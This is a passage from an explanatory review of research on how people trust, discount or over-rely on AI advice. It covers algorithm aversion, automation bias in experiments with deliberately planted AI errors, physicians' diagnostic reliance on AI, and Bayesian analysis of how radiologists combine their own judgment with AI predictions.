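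People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and personalisation seemed unnecessary (Cohen's d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37). Cohen's d is the difference between responses to AI and to humans, measured in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 58% of the time in the first case and about 36% in the second.

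Individual studies vary widely around these averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* includes an analysis that divides tasks at the median of each feature. In the group most favourable to AI, the average effect is 0.20, but the 80% prediction interval, the range that should contain the true effect in four out of five new studies, runs from −0.26 to 0.66. So a new study of such a task could quite easily find a preference for humans.

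The pooled studies measured many things besides belief in advice, such as how fair people thought automated hiring was and how they felt about service robots. All of them date from 2022 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about current chatbots. If people now think AI is more capable at more tasks, the framework predicts they will prefer it more often.

A second meta-analysis distinguishes people who judge advice as bystanders from people who must decide whether to take it. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, bystanders showed no significant preference between AI and human content, but decision-makers generally preferred human advice. This preference was weaker when the decision felt psychologically distant, for example because it had little personal relevance.

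Marta might therefore rate a chatbot's advice to a stranger as highly as a doctor's, but prefer the doctor when it's her own leg. Distance may also help explain why Logg and colleagues' participants favoured the algorithm even though they had to decide whether to take the advice. A stranger's weight and a song's chart position probably mattered little to them.

### Errors by generative AI

Generative AI can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier". In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people lose more confidence when an AI fails at easy tasks than at hard ones. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts to draw 10 diagrams from written instructions. Participants saw one, three or five failures, on either the simplest or the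 most complex diagrams.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if they produced the right diagram. The rules made it best to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth. Someone who cared only about average winnings, and expected to succeed as often as the tool had in the demonstration, would bid that success rate times 50 cents. The last column of the table gives these amounts:

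| Failures seen in 10 attempts | Average bid | Success rate × 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People bid less after seeing more failures, as the researchers expected, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents between the lowest and highest failure rates, while the benchmark falls by 20. Participants' bids were also too low by this standard. They may have had good reasons to bid low, since they had to write the instructions themselves and could have doubted their skill or disliked the risk.

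Participants bid about the same whether they saw failures on easy diagrams (23 cents on average) or hard ones (25 cents), and the difference could be due to chance. Earlier studies had found that people judged a system less accurate after it failed at easy tasks. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unusual pattern of errors if they can easily learn it. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it does not show whether people judge AI errors more harshly than human ones.

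### When is it irrational to discount an algorithm?

Dietvorst and colleagues describe people as "erroneously" avoiding algorithms. But we can't conclude more broadly that people who discount algorithmic advice are irrational without knowing how accurate the algorithm is compared with the alternative, and what those people knew about that comparison.

The importance of relative accuracy is easiest to see with numerical estimates. If a person's errors and an adviser's are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate way to combine their estimates is:

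best weight on advice = (own typical error)² ÷ [(own typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

The best weight to give advice is 0.5 if the person and the adviser are equally accurate, 0.8 if the adviser's typical error is half the person's, and about 0.3 if it is one and a half times the person's. A person who moves 30% of the way toward the advice could therefore be giving it too little weight or the right amount.

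In another experiment, with 671 participants, Logg and colleagues compared the weight people gave advice with the weight it deserved. They told some participants that the advice came from one randomly chosen person out of 314, and others that it came from an algorithm based on all 314 people's estimates. On average, participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. The best weights were about 0.5 for the person and almost 1 for the algorithm, whose advice deserved more weight because averaging hundreds of estimates removes most of their random error. Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but they also underweighted it more.

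Participants in the earlier label experiments, by contrast, had no record of either source's accuracy, so they had to rely on their general expectations of algorithms and people. Formulas have a long record of outperforming human forecasters, so it was reasonable to expect more of an algorithm. Comparisons between an algorithm and a doctor are harder to judge because, as Logg and colleagues note, it is unclear how much weight a single expert deserves. A patient who prefers the doctor may be right that the doctor is more accurate.

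The participants who saw both the model and themselves perform had much better evidence. In the first admissions study it was still fairly weak. Of the 90 people who saw both, 61 saw the model do better, so about a third had some reason to back themselves. In the larger airline study, about 90% saw the model do better, and its average error was about half of theirs. The researchers asked these participants, and a control group who had seen neither forecaster, how many of the 50 states each would rank exactly right:

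| | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by people who had seen neither | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Expected by people who had seen both | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Actual performance | 6.0 | 2.2 |

The control group expected the model to be much more accurate than it was, so people who lost confidence after seeing it err were partly correcting a mistake. But people who had seen both the model's performance and their own also halved their expectations of themselves, and they still expected the model to be exactly right almost twice as often as they would be. Even so, they bet on the model less often than people who had not seen it perform. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

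Confidence ratings gave a somewhat different result. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.75 in the control group and 3.36 among people who had seen both, while confidence in their own forecasts was about 2.9 in both groups. By this measure, people seemed to hold mistakes against the model more than against themselves, although they still had more confidence in the model.

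Many participants therefore bet against the forecaster they thought was better. If they only wanted to win as much money as possible, this was irrational given their own beliefs. But the bonus was at most a dollar, and some may have preferred to rely on their own judgment. Either way, their beliefs about which forecaster was better could have been reasonable, so refusing to use an algorithm is weak evidence that a person's beliefs about it are unjustified.

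## How often do people accept AI answers that are wrong?

In several recent experiments, people accepted most of the wrong answers an AI system gave them. But the researchers usually made the AI err far more often than current systems do, so the results may not apply to ordinary use.

### From cockpits to chatbots

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation, where pilots work with systems that control the aircraft and issue warnings. They distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong signal, such as shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a real problem because the system gave no warning. According to *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, automation bias and complacency (checking a system less often than one should) have directly caused aviation accidents.

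Marta would make an error of commission if she stayed at home with a clot because the chatbot told her she had pulled a muscle. She would make an error of omission if the chatbot correctly identified a possible clot but did not mention that sudden breathlessness is an emergency, and she never thought to ask.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip, with optional help from an AI-written plan. The experimenters had deleted one key step from each AI plan so that they would know what was missing. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. In a second experiment, which randomly assigned whether people saw the advice, seeing it raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves.

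### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Most recent experiments study errors of commission. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three, with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in total. They used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

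In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven puzzles in a laboratory. The researchers gave 238 of them a chatbot, GPT-4o, which they could consult. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. It gave a short rationale with each answer.

People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who had access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. They opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

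Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Their confidence did not fall measurably when more of the advice they got was wrong. People who scored higher on a short questionnaire about trust in AI opened the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers. People who did better on a timed intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers.

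The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without the chatbot and from 51.9% to 38.9% with it. It did not measurably change how well people distinguished correct advice from wrong advice. Participants under time pressure who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of puzzles when the chatbot was correct and only 12% when it was wrong.

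In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They followed 57.7% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 80.0% in the control group, and 92.2% of its correct answers, compared with 87.6%. The gap between how often they followed correct and wrong answers was about 35 percentage points, compared with 8 in the control group, so they were better at telling the two apart and not just more suspicious. It's unclear whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because the same people received both.

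### What deferring cost

Shaw and Nave call the adoption of AI answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. But participants didn't answer before they could consult the chatbot, so this count includes people who would have given the same wrong answer without it. There were probably many of them, since people without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong in the first experiment.

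The chatbot was wrong about half the time. If exactly half its answers were wrong in the first experiment, people with access to it got about 51% of the puzzles right, slightly more than people without it. In the third experiment, half its answers appear to have been wrong, because the published overall averages are midway between the averages for correct and wrong advice. The table compares people's accuracy with and without access to the chatbot.

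| Group | Without chatbot | With chatbot | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | about 51% | +5 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | +5 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 38.9% | +6 |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | +7 |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | −1 |

These differences are rough estimates, especially in the last two experiments, where each person answered only one puzzle without the chatbot. But there is no sign that access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time made people less accurate overall. In the first experiment, correct advice prevented about 46% of the errors people would otherwise have made, while wrong advice prevented about 31% of the correct answers.

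Whether an unreliable aid helps depends partly on how well people do without it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that research on automation suggests aids less than about 70–75% reliable can be worse than none. But most of these participants were right less than half the time on their own, so they had little to lose by consulting a chatbot that was right half the time. Participants who received payment and feedback were right 64% of the time without the chatbot, and they gained nothing from access to it.

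We can use the results of the first experiment to estimate what would happen with a more accurate chatbot, if people used it in the same way:

accuracy with the chatbot = (71.0% × share of its answers that are correct) + (31.5% × share that are wrong)

| Chatbot's accuracy | Predicted accuracy of people with access | Accuracy from always following it |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 46% | 36% |
| 50% | 51% | 50% |
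| 80% | 63% | 80% |
| 95% | 69% | 95% |

By this estimate, access to the chatbot does more good than harm if it is right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, people would lose far more by not consulting it than by following its errors. The estimate is only illustrative, because people would probably use a more accurate chatbot differently.

The experiments show that many people missed errors they could have caught. Anyone can check an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle by adding up the two prices. So even if someone had good general reasons to trust the chatbot, an internalist could object to their belief that the ball costs 10 cents, because they could easily have found a stronger reason to reject it. The strength of this objection depends on how much checking we can reasonably expect of someone with nothing at stake.

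Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal. In Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, Shaw describes the experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of real use.

### Giving up "I don't know"

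The puzzle experiments measured whether people answered correctly, but not whether they would rather have given no answer. Suspending judgement, which means neither believing nor disbelieving a claim, matters to justification because it is often the only reasonable response to poor evidence. If Marta has no idea what is wrong with her leg, she can say so and ask for a scan instead of believing the least unlikely diagnosis.

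*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online texts seldom mention, and the model's answers were almost always wrong.

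In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the share of questions on which people suspended judgement.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
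| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

The fourth experiment displayed the advice automatically, and the effect was about the same as when people had to ask for it. When no money was at stake, people with AI answered more questions but got 9.2% of all the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the second experiment, which measured confidence, people with AI rated theirs at 75.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

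Under the payment rule, answering makes money on average only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. In the third experiment, people with AI and money at stake were right on 16% of questions and wrong on about 76%, so they lost roughly 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent per question.

In the second experiment, people who had access to AI and had money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. If they really thought they were that likely to be right, it was sensible for them to answer, and their mistake was overconfidence.

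It is harder to say whether participants were unreasonable to be so confident. Marcoccia and colleagues made the advice wrong so that nobody could explain the results as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants did not know the chatbot was unreliable on these questions. Someone who doesn't know what colour the turtle is, but has found that chatbots usually get facts about films right, has some reason to accept the chatbot's answer. A reliabilist faces the generality problem again, because asking a chatbot about films may be a reliable process even if asking this one about minor visual details is not.

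Two results suggest that participants could still have done better with what they knew. The fall in correct answers implies that some people gave a wrong AI answer to a question they could have answered correctly themselves. When money was at stake, people asked for advice less often and got more answers right, although the advice was the same. They apparently had some grounds for doubt that they didn't act on when no money was at stake.

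Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether people stop suspending judgement to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If they do, it will often be an improvement, since a person who knew nothing about the question would now have a reliable source. The researchers also found that several newer models often answered most of the six questions correctly.

### When the evidence is a click away

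In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), 917 participants answered three rounds of three questions about news and history, and could watch short videos that contained the answers. Some had only the videos. Others also had a chatbot that had processed the same videos, so they could check its answers against the original source. For one group, the chatbot was helpful in the first two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

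The researchers recorded whether each person had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. People with the misleading chatbot got about 20% of the questions right when they had not watched that part. When they had watched it, their accuracy was only 5 to 9 percentage points lower than that of people with no chatbot. Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

People chose whether to watch, so some of this difference may come from differences between those who watched and those who didn't. The videos lasted from half a minute to under four minutes, so checking was easy. Yet in the final round, people with the misleading chatbot answered 45% of questions about short videos and 60% of questions about longer ones without watching the relevant part.

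A minority did become more careful when the chatbot was misleading. For short videos, people asked the chatbot and then watched the relevant part on 16% of questions, compared with 8% when the chatbot was helpful. For longer videos, the share was 14%, compared with 10%.

People had also learned to rely on the chatbot, watching less and asking it more in the last round than in the first. Møller and colleagues say their results reflect trust that people formed when the chatbot was helpful, not how people respond to a deceptive chatbot in general. After two rounds of good answers, participants had some evidence that it was reliable, but only if they had checked those answers.

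A helpful chatbot improved accuracy about as much as a misleading one reduced it. For longer videos, people who hadn't watched the relevant part were about 35 percentage points more accurate with the helpful chatbot than with none, and about 32 points less accurate with the misleading one. Relying on the chatbot without checking would therefore raise overall accuracy if it were right in clearly more than half of cases.

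### Physicians with wrong advice

Physicians might resist bad advice better than these participants did, because they know far more about diagnosis than the participants knew about old films. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The recommendations were unaltered for one group and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

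Reviewers who did not know the physicians' group assignments gave their reasoning an average score of 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians who were shown planted errors were right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong, and the errors led them to miss a diagnosis they would otherwise have made in more than a quarter of those cases.

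The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have alone. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

In another set of experiments, physicians saw evidence that the AI was wrong but did not fully correct for it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI classified fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The medicine worked equally well for both groups, and the physicians could see whether each patient recovered after treatment. They still judged it more effective for the patients the AI had called highly sensitive, according to DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026). In the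 second experiment, patients recovered equally often with and without the medicine, but the physicians did not recognise that it was useless.

Feedback worked better in the puzzle experiments, perhaps because participants learned directly whether each answer was right. The physicians had to infer the AI's error by comparing recovery rates across many patients.

### From planted errors to rare ones

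Researchers plant errors because they need enough wrong answers to study, so the error rates in these experiments are high. The AI was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, in half of the cases for one group of physicians, and almost always in the film experiments. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a later trial with the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again put errors in three of six cases. Even experiments with mostly correct advice use error rates that would be high for a current system on easy questions. The AI gave 6 wrong answers out of 30 in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022), and the two AIs in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) were wrong 29% and 36% of the time.

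How much this matters depends on what one wants to know. The share of wrong answers that people accept is different from the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted:

accepted errors per answer = the AI's error rate × the share of its errors that people accept

If people accept 80% of an AI's errors, they accept 40 wrong answers per 100 when the AI is wrong half the time, and 0.8 per 100 when it is wrong 1% of the time. With the more accurate AI, they would accept only 1 wrong answer per 100 even if they stopped checking altogether.

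In studies where the AI's errors occur naturally, the two figures can differ widely. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians an AI assistant for exam-style questions about skin disease. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up the correct answer in 17 of these, which is 35% of those cases but only 2% of all answers.

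Other studies with natural errors report similarly low rates. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate in only 0.6% of observations after seeing the AI's answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, AI misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they were right at first. Neither percentage shows how well people catch errors, because the denominators include cases where the AI was right.

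In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who initially disagreed with the AI accepted its diagnosis 79% of the time, about as often as the puzzle solvers followed wrong answers. But 96% of the diagnoses they accepted were correct. When they rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final answer was correct 32% of the time. So a high acceptance rate can be a serious problem with one system and appropriate with another.

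People may also accept a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research suggesting that people become more complacent with highly reliable systems and detect more failures when reliability is lower. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes an extreme case, in which systems fail once in 10 million hours of use and their operators tend to underestimate the possibility of failure. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) raises the same concern about accurate medical chatbots.

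A similar effect appears when people search for rare targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label data for AI systems missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets. If the same is true of wrong AI answers, people may miss a larger share of them when 1% of answers are wrong than they did in the experiments with planted errors.

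*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports, however, that people rely on automation more as it becomes more reliable, but not by as much as they should. So with a very accurate AI, they may miss most of its rare errors and still lose more by rejecting its correct answers than by accepting its wrong ones.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the wrong answers that people find tempting, which probably made its errors harder to catch. But anyone could check them with simple arithmetic, whereas a strong medical system may err mainly on cases that also confuse physicians.

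It would be difficult to measure directly how people respond to rare errors. If an AI is wrong once in 100 answers, a participant would have to consider 2,000 answers on average to see 20 errors. Workplace records can cover that many answers, but they often do not show which ones were wrong. For example, this information was missing for the radiologists who came to reject fewer of their AI tool's findings.

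## Do professionals revise their beliefs as much as AI evidence warrants?

Experts often receive an AI's answer as a probability, so they must decide how far to move their own estimate toward it, not just whether to accept it. Economists compare these revisions with Bayes' rule, which gives how much a belief should change given the evidence. In a large experiment, radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and counted some evidence twice. But applying the rule correctly required facts the radiologists did not have, so these errors alone do not show that their beliefs were unjustified.

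### Bayes' rule and evidence counted twice

Bayes' rule is simplest when stated in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before seeing new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds she should give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If an AI flags 80% of patients who have a condition and 20% of those who don't, its flag has a likelihood ratio of 4.

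Suppose a radiologist reads an X-ray and thinks there is a 30% chance that the patient has the condition. Her odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The AI flags the patient. Taken alone, the flag has a likelihood ratio of 4, but the AI examined the same image and probably responded to some of the same shadows she did. Among patients whose X-rays look like this one to her, a flag is only twice as likely when the condition is present as when it is absent.

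| How she treats the flag | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for what she has already seen | 0.43 × 2 = 0.86 | 46% |
| Treats it as independent evidence | 0.43 × 4 = 1.71 | 63% |
| Treats it as independent, but gives it half its weight | 0.43 × √4 = 0.86 | 46% |

In the second row, she counts the shadows twice, an error that economists call correlation neglect or signal dependence neglect. In the third row, she makes the same error but also gives the AI half its proper weight in log terms, which means taking the square root of the likelihood ratio. The two errors cancel, and she arrives at the right answer.

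To measure such errors, economists fit a regression based on work by David Grether in 1980:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

A person who follows Bayes' rule has a = 1 and b = 1, as long as the researcher uses the correct likelihood ratio. If b is below 1, she underweights the AI. The radiologist in the third row would have b = 1 if the researcher used a ratio of 2, and b = 0.5 if the researcher used 4. Researchers therefore can't tell how much weight people give an AI without working out how much its evidence overlaps with the evidence those people already have.

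### The radiology experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, used only the X-ray.

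For each possible finding, radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some could win a $120 bonus under a scoring rule that made it best to report their true estimates, but this made no significant difference to the results. The researchers used three designs:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 under each of the four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice.
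- 33 radiologists each read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists each read 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

Only the second and third designs show how a radiologist's estimate for the same patient changed.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each estimate with the average opinion of five chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's estimate with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the AI's lacked.

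Seeing the AI's predictions moved radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the clinical history reduced the average distance from the verdict by 4%. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident that a finding was absent less accurate. Extra information can't make a person who applies Bayes' rule with correct beliefs less accurate on average, since she could ignore it. The radiologists must therefore have misjudged what the AI's predictions meant or combined them wrongly with their own readings.

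Agarwal and colleagues fitted Grether's regression under three assumptions about what radiologists took into account:

| Assumption about the radiologists | a (own estimate) | b (AI) |
|---|---|---|
| They treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| They allow for their own reading of the same finding | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| They also allow for the patient's other findings | 1.02 | 0.53 |

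The first version fitted the data much better than the others, which is the evidence that radiologists counted shared evidence twice. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance. All three versions imply that radiologists underweighted the AI, though by different amounts. With the first set of weights, the radiologist in the worked example would move from 30% to about 40%, rather than the warranted 46%.

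In that example, underweighting offsets the double counting, but it cannot do so when the double counting pushes a person in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist thinks a patient has a 60% chance of it, and the AI predicts 30%. Taken alone, the AI's prediction is evidence for the condition, because 30% is well above 10%. But if the AI usually predicts 70% for images that look this bad to her, a prediction of only 30% is evidence against the condition. If she treats the prediction as independent of her own assessment, she will raise her estimate when she should lower it.

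This helps explain why uncertain predictions did harm. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas the researchers' Bayesian benchmark lowered them. In 22.5% of assessments, someone who ignored the overlap would have revised their estimate in the wrong direction, and the AI's prediction increased the average distance between radiologists' estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4 percentage points. In another 25%, that person would have revised in the right direction without going too far, and the prediction reduced the distance by almost 10 points. In the remaining cases, that person might have gone too far, and the distance grew by about 3 points. These gains and losses roughly cancel, so the average effect was close to zero.

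### Giving each case to the AI or the radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues used these results to work out whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI should read each X-ray. They assumed a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI nothing, and compared the three options at each level of the AI's prediction.

The best arrangement depends on the cost of missing a finding. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. Even if a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in only about half of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The AI alone did better than a radiologist with AI when it was confident, and its uncertain predictions made radiologists perform worse, so combining the two was best in few cases. It would be best in many more if radiologists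 combined the evidence correctly.

The argument takes radiologists' behaviour as fixed, although training might improve it. They might also behave differently under the new arrangement. For example, a radiologist who received a case without a prediction could infer that the AI was uncertain about it. Agarwal and colleagues considered one finding at a time, and they caution that their conclusion may not apply to generative AI.

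The results may also change as AI improves. In Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, a mathematical model divides the effect of AI advice into two parts:

benefit of advice = value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge − loss from using it badly

In the model, the loss comes from people treating overlapping evidence as independent. If little of the AI's information overlaps with the person's, advice helps even when the AI is weak. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI does more harm than good, but advice from a stronger one helps. With high overlap, either the person alone or the AI alone always does better than the person with advice. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better.

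The model leaves out underweighting, which would limit the harm from double counting. It also assumes that the AI keeps using the same sources as it improves, so its overlap with radiologists' knowledge stays about the same. An AI that began to read clinical histories as well as X-rays would add to that overlap, but it would also give more new information to a radiologist who had missed something in the history.

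### When the AI gives a verdict without a probability

CheXpert gave radiologists exact probabilities, but many systems only issue an alert or a recommendation. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested how people respond to this kind of advice. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its recommendations.) The researchers showed 377 US adults 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of estimates.

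The AI was correct in about 76% of cases. Participants' estimates were on the correct side of 50% in 62% of cases before the AI's advice and 66% after it. They left their estimates unchanged in 79% of cases.

The AI recommended "Over 21" for 82.5% of people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, so this recommendation had a likelihood ratio of 2.75. The table compares participants' average revisions with those Bayes' rule would give if the recommendation were independent of what they had seen in the photograph. The middle two rows use the midpoint of a ten-point range as the first estimate.

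| First estimate that the person is over 21 | AI's recommendation | Average final estimate | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| about 45% | Over 21 | about 53% | about 69% |
| about 55% | Under 21 | about 47% | about 23% |
| 98% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

By this standard, participants revised their estimates far too much when the AI contradicted one they were nearly sure of, and far too little when they were unsure. When the AI agreed with an estimate they were nearly sure of, they hardly changed it.

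A regression with a single weight for the AI cannot reproduce this pattern. Grether's regression, fitted to these data, again implied underweighting (b = 0.51), but it captured only 42% of the predictable variation in people's revisions. A simpler rule captured 91%. Under this rule, people keep their estimate if it already agrees with the recommendation, and otherwise move about 56% of the way toward 50%. However, a version of Grether's regression described about a third of people better than a more flexible version of the simple rule did.

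About half the participants learned how accurate the AI was overall and how often it was right about people over and under 21. They revised their estimates in much the same way as those who learned nothing about its accuracy.

Kovach and colleagues also reanalysed the radiology data and found suggestive evidence of a similar pattern. When the AI was fairly certain, radiologists changed their estimates more if they had been nearly sure and the AI contradicted them than if they had been unsure. The weight of 0.26 may therefore be an average of quite different responses rather than a constant discount that radiologists apply to AI. The reanalysis is less conclusive than the main experiment because it is harder to tell when a prediction of, for example, 70% contradicts someone's estimate.

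It is not clear that people underweight advice only when it comes from AI. Kovach and colleagues examined data from an earlier experiment in which lay people received the same advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and found similar revisions under both labels.

### Knowing one's own accuracy and the AI's

People use the same AI tool very differently. In the study of AI alerts for blood clots in the lungs, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted almost all. In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of radiologists became more accurate with AI. A more accurate radiologist has more reason to overrule the AI, so these differences could be reasonable, but only if radiologists know how accurate they are.

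In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested whether this knowledge matters. They gave 732 US adults the same kind of age-guessing task, and some received an AI's probability for half of the photographs. They measured each person's ability (the share of photographs judged correctly without AI) and calibration (how closely the person's average confidence matched that share). Someone who is 75% confident on average and right 75% of the time is well calibrated by this measure.

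AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People with lower ability gained more. Among people of equal ability, they gained about 1.4 points more for each standard deviation of better calibration. People with low ability who knew it gained the most, at nearly 10 points. Most participants were overconfident, and 68% of those with AI did worse than they would have by copying its answers. Overconfident people lost more when the AI was right, and underconfident people lost more when it was wrong.

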